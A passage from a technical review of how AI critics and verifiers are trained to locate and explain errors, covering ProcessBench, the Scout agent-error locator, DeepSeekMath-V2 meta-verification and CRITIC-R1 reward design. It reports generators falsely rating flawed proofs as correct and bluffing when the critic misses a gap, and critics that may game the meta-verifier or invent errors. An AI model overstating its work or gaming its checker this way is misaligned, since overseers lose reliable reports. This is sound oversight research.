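The weighted average P gives more weight to high estimates, but every step gets some. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while P is 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Training on a solution with a wrong final answer mostly raises the estimates that are already high, while training on one with a right answer lowers them all. Steps that often appear in successful solutions therefore tend to keep low estimates, even when they also appear in failed ones.

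### What the labels are worth on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench*'s F1 score penalises a critic that can only locate errors or only recognise error-free solutions. For example, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 98.5% of the error-free arithmetic solutions but located only 45.9% of the errors. The average of these two figures is 72.2, but the F1 score is 62.6.

The table compares scores for one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, after training with different labels. The first and last rows come from Zheng and colleagues, and the others from Jia and colleagues.

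| Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (the model only gets a prompt) | 19.9 |
| Rollouts | 27.8 |
| Final answers, with equal credit for every step | 32.5 |
| Rollouts, with a loss that ranks the steps | 38.1 |
| Final answers, weakest-link method | 40.2 |
| Human labels for every step | 56.5 |

Among the methods that use no human step labels, the weakest-link method had the best average score, but at least one of the methods that need fewer resources beat it on the two Olympiad-level subsets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also found that large-scale step supervision gave the best overall result, and that a model trained on automatic step labels scored very low.

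Human labels may help mainly because they judge the whole solution correctly, and less because they mark the right step. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues reduced human step labels to one label per solution, which recorded only whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way nearly matched one trained on the full step labels. Unlike a final-answer label, this label also flags faulty reasoning behind a right answer. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported it for the value of α that scored best on the benchmark.

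Step labels also matter less than reasoning ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. The critics in *RefCritic* were trained without step labels and also beat every score in the table. *ProcessBench* is therefore now more useful for comparing ways of training small critics than for measuring the strongest models.

### Scout: locating the first mistake in an agent's run

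Agent runs are a harder test because they are long and the environment responds to each action. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,423 of their runs, called TRAVERSE, and trained a 4-billion-parameter locator called Scout. They count a step as an error if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, rather than just reading.
- The decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
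- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on which step contained the mistake, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers first gave this definition to six large models and asked them to find the first mistake. The table shows how often each model named the exact step in failed runs.

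| Model | Software engineering (%) | Computer use (%) | Bioinformatics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 22.7 | 52.6 |

The bioinformatics runs are much shorter, which probably explains the higher scores. The models often came close to the mistake, with GPT-5.5 landing within three steps of it in 48.7% of the software runs. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the failed runs, flagging only 32%. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do.

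Scout's training began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,904 runs from software engineering and computer use. The labels showed which steps were wrong but not why, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an analysis of every step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched all the labels. Scout learned to write these analyses without being given the labels.

The next stage was reinforcement learning using GRPO, with four analyses per run. The simplest reward would be 1 if every step's verdict matched its label and 0 otherwise, but this gives little signal on long runs. If Scout judges each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every step of a 30-step run right in 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of attempts. All four analyses in a group then fail about 84% of the time, and Scout learns nothing from those groups.

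The researchers also considered averaging two recalls: R_c, the share of correct steps that Scout accepts, and R_i, the share of incorrect steps that it catches. But a critic that approves everything gets an average of 0.5. About 91% of the steps in the data are correct, so this would be a tempting habit. For failed runs, the researchers instead used

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0).

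The product is 0 if the critic approves everything or rejects everything. The second term gives Scout some reward before it can locate any mistakes. For a correct run, Scout gets the full reward if it approves every step and no reward if it marks any step as wrong.

The next table compares the three rewards on an invented failed run with 25 correct and 5 incorrect steps.

| Scout's verdicts | All steps must match | Average recall | Scout's reward |
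|---|---|---|---|
| Every step judged correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Catches 3 of 5 errors, with 2 false alarms | 0 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Approves every step | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects every step | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

This reward weights all wrong steps equally, although the benchmark tests only whether the critic finds the first one. If one of the two false alarms in the second row came before the first real error, Scout would misidentify the first error and still receive a reward of 0.69.

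Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models on 258 runs that it had not trained on. It was also more accurate on runs from bioinformatics, a field its training did not cover. This is good evidence that training on a few thousand labeled runs can matter more than size for this task. Some of the advantage may come from learning how these particular annotators applied the definition, since the larger models had only the prompt.

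Rahman and colleagues also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Scout chooses | 90.2 | 78.0 |

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on it amounts to about five tasks. Scout ranked the attempts by the probability that each was correct, so this experiment tests its verdicts rather than its ability to locate errors. No agent used Scout's output to repair a run.

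### Locating one's own errors

A generator can also try to locate its own errors, and it does better when its reasoning is divided into separate thoughts. Samanta and colleagues had models write one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. The model then read its numbered thoughts and named the first wrong one. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and quoted the passage they judged to be wrong. The tests covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and used only solutions with wrong answers.

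The main measure was whether the text before the chosen point was free of errors, using the three commercial models as the reference. It was error-free in 60–80% of cases with numbered thoughts, but in only 30–45% with continuous text. A model could score 100% by always choosing its first thought, but the larger models didn't do this, since their choices clustered around the reference step. The comparison still somewhat favors numbered thoughts, because the reference models agreed less often about continuous text and their labels there are less reliable.

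These models were told that their answers were wrong. When they had to judge that themselves, revision made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than 0.062 ÷ (0.062 + 0.109) = 36% of the original answers are right. Samanta and colleagues got a net improvement by returning to the original answer whenever the model rejected a solution but could not find an error in it, or ran out of attempts.

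### Whether location helps repair

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and repairing them separately. Human annotators marked the first mistake in solutions by Google's PaLM 2, except in a bracket-matching task, where a program did most of the labeling. The best of five models, GPT-4, found the right location in 52.9% of cases overall.

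To test repair, the researchers deleted the marked step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step in its place and continued the solution. In a control condition, they chose the restart point at random.

| Task | Repair rate, true location (%) | Repair rate, random location (%) | Damage rate, true location (%) | Damage rate, random location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
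| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Supplying the true error location raised the repair rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. The damage rates are less certain, because four of the tasks had only 45 correct answers each. They also reflect more than the effect of knowing the location, because the procedure used the labels to leave error-free solutions unchanged.

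The random control shows that keeping a mistake in the context hurts. Tyen and colleagues did not compare restarting at the mistake with a completely new attempt, so their results don't show that restarting there works better. They also simulated imperfect locators and found that, for most tasks, repairs outweighed damage once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. A small locator they trained on the other tasks was right only 6–38% of the time.

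Newer results support the same conclusion. In the tests with numbered thoughts, restarting from an error-free beginning succeeded two to four times as often as restarting from one that still contained an error. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the problems on which a model finds its errors may also be easier for it to solve.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, a second paper by the same group (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), includes a controlled comparison, but for training the generator rather than revising a particular answer. The generator restarts failed solutions and learns from which continuations succeed. In one version it chooses the restart point by locating its own error, and in the other the point is random. On programming problems, the version with self-located restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times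 faster. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO without restarts. About half of the self-located restart points came too late, after the error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the restart point came early enough, and in 16.3% when it came too late.

All these experiments use the error's location as the point to restart from. None compares giving the generator the same written critique with and without a location. *CRITIC-R1* comes closer to that comparison, since it trains its critic with a separate reward for locating the error.

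Rahman and colleagues found that noticing a mistake may not be enough for an agent to recover from it. In software engineering, agents went on to solve the task in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed their first mistake. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. This doesn't contradict the restart experiments. A model judged whether the agents had noticed, and the agents may have noticed too late or misunderstood what was wrong. The restart experiments also removed the mistake, whereas these agents had to continue from the state it had created, which can be impossible to undo if, for example, they had deleted the only copy of a file.

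## Checking that the stated error is real

A critique can name a step, give a reason and reach the right verdict, yet describe an error that doesn't exist. When Tang and colleagues read *RefCritic*'s critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed analysis. The problem is harder to avoid with mathematical proofs because they often have no final answer, so a developer can't easily score a critique by whether it leads to a correct revision. One remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model, the meta-verifier, reads the proof and the critique and judges whether the errors named in the critique exist and justify its verdict.

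### Grading proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a critic to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of them on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof.
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details.
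- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The critic reads the problem and the proof, summarises any errors it finds and predicts the score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the critic's, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

multiplied by a format reward that is 0 if the critique lacks the required parts. Like the verdict reward, this formula ignores the errors that the critic names, so a critique that gives a flawed proof the right low score for a made-up reason still earns the full reward.

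To close this gap, mathematicians also rated a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1. A critique gets 0 if all the errors it names are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, unless it describes something inaccurately or gives a score that its own findings don't support, in which case it gets 0.5. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings, and then trained the critic with the reward

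R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique.

Suppose a generator has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. It factorises the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), states that one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6. The proof doesn't state that at least one of the integers is even, and experts score it 0.5. The table shows four possible critiques, all correctly formatted, and their GRPO advantages with and without the extra factor.

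| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Advantage, R_score only | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5; the proof doesn't show that the product is even | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Score 0.5; the factorisation is wrong | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.41 |
| Score 0.5; both complaints | 1 | 0.5 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Score 1; no errors | 0.5 | 1 | −1.73 | 0 |

With the product, training makes the invented error less likely instead of reinforcing it.

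The extra factor also strengthens the critic's incentive to report no errors when it is uncertain about a possible flaw. The last critique gets a full R_meta because the meta-verifier has instructions to accept any critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only R_score penalises the omission, and approving this flawed proof now earns more than rejecting it for a false reason. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, since the critic's scores were as accurate after the change as before.

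A conditional reward of this kind teaches a critic little about explanations while its verdicts are poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained image critics in two ways, with a similar product reward and with verdicts and explanations as separate tasks. Separate training raised accuracy on their benchmark from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another. The gains are probably small because half of their training images were correct. Even a critic that guesses is right half the time, so the product reward blocks at most about half of the signal.

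### How far to trust the rise from 0.85 to 0.96

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the reward. The gain on held-out proofs shows that the critic didn't just memorise its training examples, but it may have learned to write what this meta-verifier accepts rather than to find real errors. The average also includes critiques that report no errors, which nearly always get a 1, so critiques that did name errors must have averaged less than 0.85 before the change.

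Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the final critic's critiques. They report that the labels their system produced automatically agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. Experts also graded the system's best proofs of contest problems, and where a proof fell short, the model had typically identified the real flaws itself. This observation is encouraging but informal, and it covers only a handful of problems.

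### Rewarding a generator for admitting its errors

The same team used the critic to train a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a self-assessment in the same format as the critic's, and used the reward

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self).

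R_proof is the critic's score for the proof. R_self is high if the generator's own score for the proof is close to the critic's and the errors the generator names are real. As before, R_self is the product of these two parts.

| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 1; no errors | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Score 0.5; names the gap | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Score 1; no errors | 0.50 |
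| 0 | Score 0; names the error | 0.24 |
| 0 | Score 1; no errors | 0 |

For any given proof, the generator gets more reward for assessing it honestly than for bluffing. It gets even more for a better proof, so it gains nothing by writing bad proofs and confessing to them. Its best strategy is to find a flaw and repair it before answering.

The scheme depends on the critic being right. If the critic overlooks a gap and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the gap and scores its own proof 0.5 receives at most 0.88, while one that claims the proof is perfect receives 1.

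### Labelling new proofs by repeated checking

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need more time to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports errors, the meta-verifier gives m independent opinions. The critique counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
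3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid error, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are dropped.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is needed. Suppose a single critique finds the flaw in a bad proof 20% of the time and makes up an error in a good proof 5% of the time. With 16 critiques, at least one finds the real flaw in 97% of bad proofs, but at least one makes up an error in 56% of good proofs. Now suppose each critique that reports an error gets five opinions, and each opinion confirms a real flaw 80% of the time and an invented one 20% of the time. If a proof is marked down whenever a majority of opinions confirms at least one critique, the procedure still catches 96% of bad proofs and wrongly marks down only about 5% of good ones.

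The calculation assumes that errors in the critiques and opinions are independent. If a flaw is too subtle for this critic ever to notice, more critiques won't help, and the proof enters the training data with a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

### Revising proofs until the critic finds nothing

Shao and colleagues tested repeated revision on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In each of 32 separate runs per problem, the generator wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it up to seven times. The trained critic then scored the proofs. Average scores rose with the number of revisions allowed, and the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above the average. However, the generator could have been learning to get high scores from the critic rather than to write valid proofs.

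Human experts graded the final proofs from a larger search. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof. It then repeatedly selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques (preferring those that reported errors), and wrote a revision for every pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. All the fully solved problems had passed every check, which is good evidence that this critic's repeated approval is informative about whether a proof is correct. The results don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because they include no comparable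 system trained without it. The researchers also didn't compare revising proofs with using the same amount of computation to generate new ones.

### Comparing the stated error with an expert's

A more direct test is to have experts mark the errors first and then check whether critics find the same ones. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues did this for 888 model-written proofs of university-level and doctoral-level problems. *ProcessBench*'s annotators stopped at the first wrong step, but these experts read each proof to the end because the first error is often trivial. They distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

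A critic's stated error counts as a match only if it concerns the same step and gives essentially the same reason. The open model gpt-oss-120b compares each critique with the experts' notes and assigns one of four grades to a critique of a flawed proof:

- 1 if it finds the first fatal error and all relevant recoverable ones, without any significant false claims.
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses some recoverable ones or makes minor false claims.
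- 0.5 if it rejects the proof for weak or wrong reasons.
- 0 if it approves the proof.

The table shows six of the eleven models tested. The last column shows the average grade of a correct rejection, which is the graded score divided by the share of flawed proofs rejected.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Graded score on flawed proofs | Average grade per rejection |
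|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 0.83 |

Grading the models' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered the eleven models' scores on flawed proofs by an average of 12.3 points. Kong and colleagues conclude that verdicts alone substantially overstate how well models check proofs. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though. GPT-5.5's average grade of 0.75 could mean that it nearly always found the fatal error but missed some small ones, or that its reasons were perfect in about half its rejections and bad in the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 approved most of the flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons usually matched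 the experts'.

A stated error can also be real but too small to justify the verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and in 94 of those it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a serious error. A meta-verifier that checked only whether the omission or notation was there would have accepted these rejections.

Kong and colleagues then used the four grades as a reward to train a 35-billion-parameter critic. The next table shows its results on 94 held-out proofs as they added components one at a time. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

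| Training or procedure | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Graded reward instead | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| + more expert-labeled difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| + repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| + reject if any of eight checks rejects | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

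Rewarding the critic for its reasons added 4.8 percentage points to the share of flawed proofs it rejected, without lowering the share of valid proofs it accepted. The test is small, so this is a difference of fewer than five proofs. Adding valid examples had a much larger effect on the balanced score. The table covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the critic's reasons improved.

### Rewarding a judge's reasons

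Developers also reward reasons outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues reward a judge for giving reasons that match human annotators' points. Each reason can match at most one point, so a broad remark can't earn credit for several. The reward also depends on the order of the reasons. For each matching reason, they calculate the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one, then add these shares and divide by the number of human points.

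Suppose the annotators made four points and the model's list matches two of them. If the matches come first and second, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.50. If they come fourth and fifth, after three empty remarks, it is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16. Multiplying this reward by the verdict reward produced the improvements in reasons and verdicts described earlier. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

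Wang and colleagues also used the better judge to train a general language model, and compared it with a model trained using a judge that was itself trained only on verdicts. On creative-writing prompts, the model trained with the better judge scored 69.1% and the other scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

*R-Align* (2026) is stricter, giving a judge 1 if its verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts its analysis, and 0 otherwise. Both methods need a reference judgement. *Judging the Justification* needs no reference and scores an argument for soundness, coverage and how well it supports the decision. Scoring coverage addresses a weakness of the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which never penalises a critique for omissions.

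A method that compares reasons has to define a match narrowly enough to exclude vague remarks, though some only measure word overlap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has GPT-5.5 reduce each known error to one specific defect, such as a false statement or a missing hypothesis. A critic gets credit only if it finds that defect.

### Who checks the checker

If a critic needs a meta-verifier because it may invent errors, the meta-verifier may need its own checker, and so on. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a stated error is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. Given the critique "step 4 divides by x, which may be zero", for example, the meta-verifier only has to check whether step 4 divides by x and whether x can be zero. The argument doesn't apply to a critique that reports no errors, because confirming that means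 searching the whole proof again.

The reply has strong support where experts have already marked the errors. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of flawed proofs on its own, but agreed with human experts in 96.7% of cases when it graded other models' critiques against the experts' notes. Wang and colleagues likewise got almost identical scores from a weak and a strong matching model. In these systems the chain of checkers ends with a person. But the comparison is easy because an expert has already found the errors, and Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert annotations to train their critic. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has to judge new critiques without such notes, and no one has published a comparable figure for it.

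*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests the more general claim that judging critiques is easier than writing them. Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, reading and reasoning. Some answered directly. Others wrote critiques, reading two people's answers before choosing their own, and others read two of these critiques as well as the answers. The table shows their average accuracy over five sets of 64 questions. The last column uses majority votes so that each method takes about the same total effort.

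| Task | Accuracy of one person (%) | Accuracy with equal effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 64.3 | 75.8 |
| Criticise two answers | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Judge two critiques | 80.3 | 80.3 |

Judging critiques was also quicker than writing them, taking 13.8 minutes per question compared with 15.4. But with equal effort, it was only 1.6 points more accurate than a vote among critics, or about one question in 64. Most of the extra level's apparent benefit therefore came from the additional work put into it. The participants were choosing answers rather than confirming particular errors, so the experiment supports the reply only indirectly.

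Language models did worse at the same task. Wen and colleagues gave two small models one right and one wrong critique on questions the models often got wrong. Gemma 2 9B then chose the right answer 46.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 55.7%. When both critiques were wrong, the models reached the right answer in fewer than 5% of cases. Neither model was trained to check critiques, and both are now old, so this is weak evidence against a trained meta-verifier. It does suggest that developers can't rely on a general model to overrule a confident mistake.

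A fixed rule can check errors that have a definite position, without adding another level of judgement. Zhang and colleagues had their critic draw a box around the faulty part of an image, and scored the box by dividing its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two covered. These critics were about as accurate as those trained with a model that compared written explanations (66.1% against 66.2%, and 67.1% against 67.0%), and computing the reward took about a thousandth of the time. Someone still has to draw the correct boxes.

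The other option is to repeat the original check. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues labeled the steps of mathematical solutions without using an answer key. In one version, a model checked each solution 16 times, and each step received the majority label. In another, the model checked once, criticized its own check and corrected it. Both methods produced better training data than a single check, and voting produced the best. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting also used far more computation than self-criticism, so the result doesn't show which works better with the same amount of computation.

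## Combining verdict, location, reason and fix in one reward

Most of the rewards described so far train one or two parts of a critique. In *CRITIC-R1* (May 2026), Xiao and colleagues score all four parts of a diagnostic critique and add up the scores. Their critic, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reviews answers generated from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation). The answers come from Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to search while it reasons. Here it searches once per question and reads five passages.

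Suppose the question is "Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?" The generator finds passages about Curie, Warsaw and Paris, and answers "the Seine". A good critique would be:

- Verdict: incorrect.
- Location: the generator's reasoning (the other options are a particular document and the final answer).
- Reason: the answer uses the city where she worked, not the city where she was born.
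- Fix: find the river that flows through Warsaw.

In the real output, a pair of tags encloses each field, so that a program can score the fields separately.

### Labels from a teacher model

An answer key can't supply a reference location, reason or fix, so a larger model acts as teacher:

1. The teacher reads the question, the generator's whole attempt, the retrieved passages and the reference answer. It writes several critiques.
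2. The most common verdict among them becomes the reference verdict.
3. A scoring rule compares the critiques that gave this verdict, and selects the one with the best keywords, location, reason and fix.

The vote determines only the verdict. The location, reason and fix come from a single critique, so the teacher's samples could disagree about where the error is without affecting the label. The teacher also sees the reference answer, as in SCRIT, so some of its critiques may describe errors that the critic has no way to find.

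The researchers labeled 5,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with critiques. They briefly fine-tuned the critic on these critiques with supervised learning, then trained it with GRPO.

### The reward and its gate

The reward has six terms:

- **Format.** A valid critique earns a small bonus. An invalid one receives a heavy penalty and nothing else.
- **Verdict.** The reward depends on both the critic's verdict and the reference verdict, as set out below.
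- **Location.** The critic earns one amount for naming the right part of the attempt, and a second for also naming the right document or step.
- **Reason.** The score s is the word overlap (F1) between the critic's reason and the teacher's. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the critic's words that occur in the teacher's text and the share of the teacher's words that occur in the critic's.
- **Fix.** Here s is a weighted average of word overlap and the share of the teacher's keywords that the fix contains.
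- **Penalty.** The critic loses reward for missing or very short fields, and for generic advice such as "search again" that doesn't say what to look for.

The reason and fix scores pass through the same curve:

reward = maximum × (exp(βs) − 1) ÷ (exp(β) − 1).

With β = 3, for example, an overlap of 0.5 earns 18% of the maximum and an overlap of 0.8 earns 53%. The curve therefore favours close copies of the teacher's text.

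The first stage of training uses only the format, verdict and penalty terms. The second uses

R = R_format + R_verdict + G × (R_location + R_reason + R_fix + R_penalty),

where the gate G is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *Critique-RL* also trains the verdict first, but its second stage rewards successful revisions. Nothing in CRITIC-R1's reward depends on a revision, so training is cheaper, and a critique that would mislead the generator can still score well.

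The gate prevents a critic with the wrong verdict from recovering the lost reward with a plausible explanation. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes what can happen without a gate. If a strict check gives a broken output 0, but a lenient judge gives it 0.4 with a weight of 0.5, the output still earns 0.2. When the rest of the group averages less than 0.2, GRPO makes the broken output more likely. As a side effect, CRITIC-R1's gate also removes the penalty for generic advice when the verdict is wrong.

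Other developers use similar gates to train generators. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) rewards a model for intermediate results that match a reference solution, but only if its final answer is right. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, and a right one up to 1.21. The gate in *What Broke & Why* (2026) rises gradually, from 0 for an answer that shares no words with the reference to 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match.

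There is little evidence on how much gates help. Xiao and colleagues don't compare their reward with an ungated version. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that a gated reward with several parts did no better than plain GRPO, although its training runs were small and noisy. The best result in favour of gates comes from programming. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a coder and a critic together and added the critic's scores to the coder's advantages. They multiplied these scores by their rank correlation with the test results for the same group of programs, so an unreliable critic had little influence. Replacing the correlation with a constant lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 46.0%.

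### When it pays to say "incorrect"

The verdict reward penalises a false alarm more than a missed error:

| Critic's verdict | Reward if the reference verdict is "correct" | Reward if it is "incorrect" | Reward if it is "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Incorrect" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Unsure" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the answer is either right or wrong, and the critic thinks it is wrong with probability p. The expected rewards are:

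- "Correct": 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p.
- "Incorrect": −1.0(1 − p) + 0.5p = 1.5p − 1.
- "Unsure": −0.1.

The first two are equal when 0.7 − p = 1.5p − 1, which gives p = 0.68. The critic should therefore flag an answer only if it is at least 68% sure the answer is wrong. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should approve everything unless more than 68% of the answers are wrong.

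| Chance that the answer is wrong | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

"Unsure" is never the best choice. Even at the threshold, where "correct" and "incorrect" earn the same on average, each earns 0.02, while "unsure" earns −0.1. This holds even if the reference verdict might itself be "unsure", because "correct" then earns 0.1 and "unsure" earns nothing. Xiao and colleagues intended the matrix to allow the critic to abstain, but training with it discourages abstaining. Consistent with this, the trained critic used both "unsure" and "incorrect" less often than the untrained one. If "unsure" earned 0.1 instead of −0.1, it would be the best verdict for p between 0.60 and 0.73.

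The 68% threshold applies to the raw reward, and GRPO weakens it. Suppose the critic writes four otherwise equally good critiques of one answer, two saying "correct" and two saying "incorrect". If the answer is right, the rewards are 0.7 and −1.0. If it is wrong, they are −0.3 and 0.5. The first gap is about twice as large, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both pairs into advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO then penalizes a false alarm no more than a missed error. Other differences within a group, such as an invalid format, restore part of the asymmetry. The exact numbers in the matrix may therefore affect the critic's caution less than the calculation suggests.

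The second stage moves the threshold again, because the gate opens for any correct verdict, including a justified "correct". If the diagnostic terms add an average of D₁ to a justified approval and D₂ to a justified rejection, the threshold becomes

p = (1.7 + D₁) ÷ (2.5 + D₁ + D₂).

With D₁ = D₂ = 1, the threshold falls to 0.60, so the critic should flag more answers. But the teacher's text for a right answer is probably more predictable, and so easier to match, than its account of a particular error. With D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.71.

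### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

The table shows results on five question-answering benchmarks, of which only HotpotQA supplied training questions. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| | NQ | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | ASQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a critic (%) | 51.6 | 48.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy with CRITIC-R1 (%) | 57.5 | 50.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
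| False alarms, untrained critic (%) | 10.9 | 17.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
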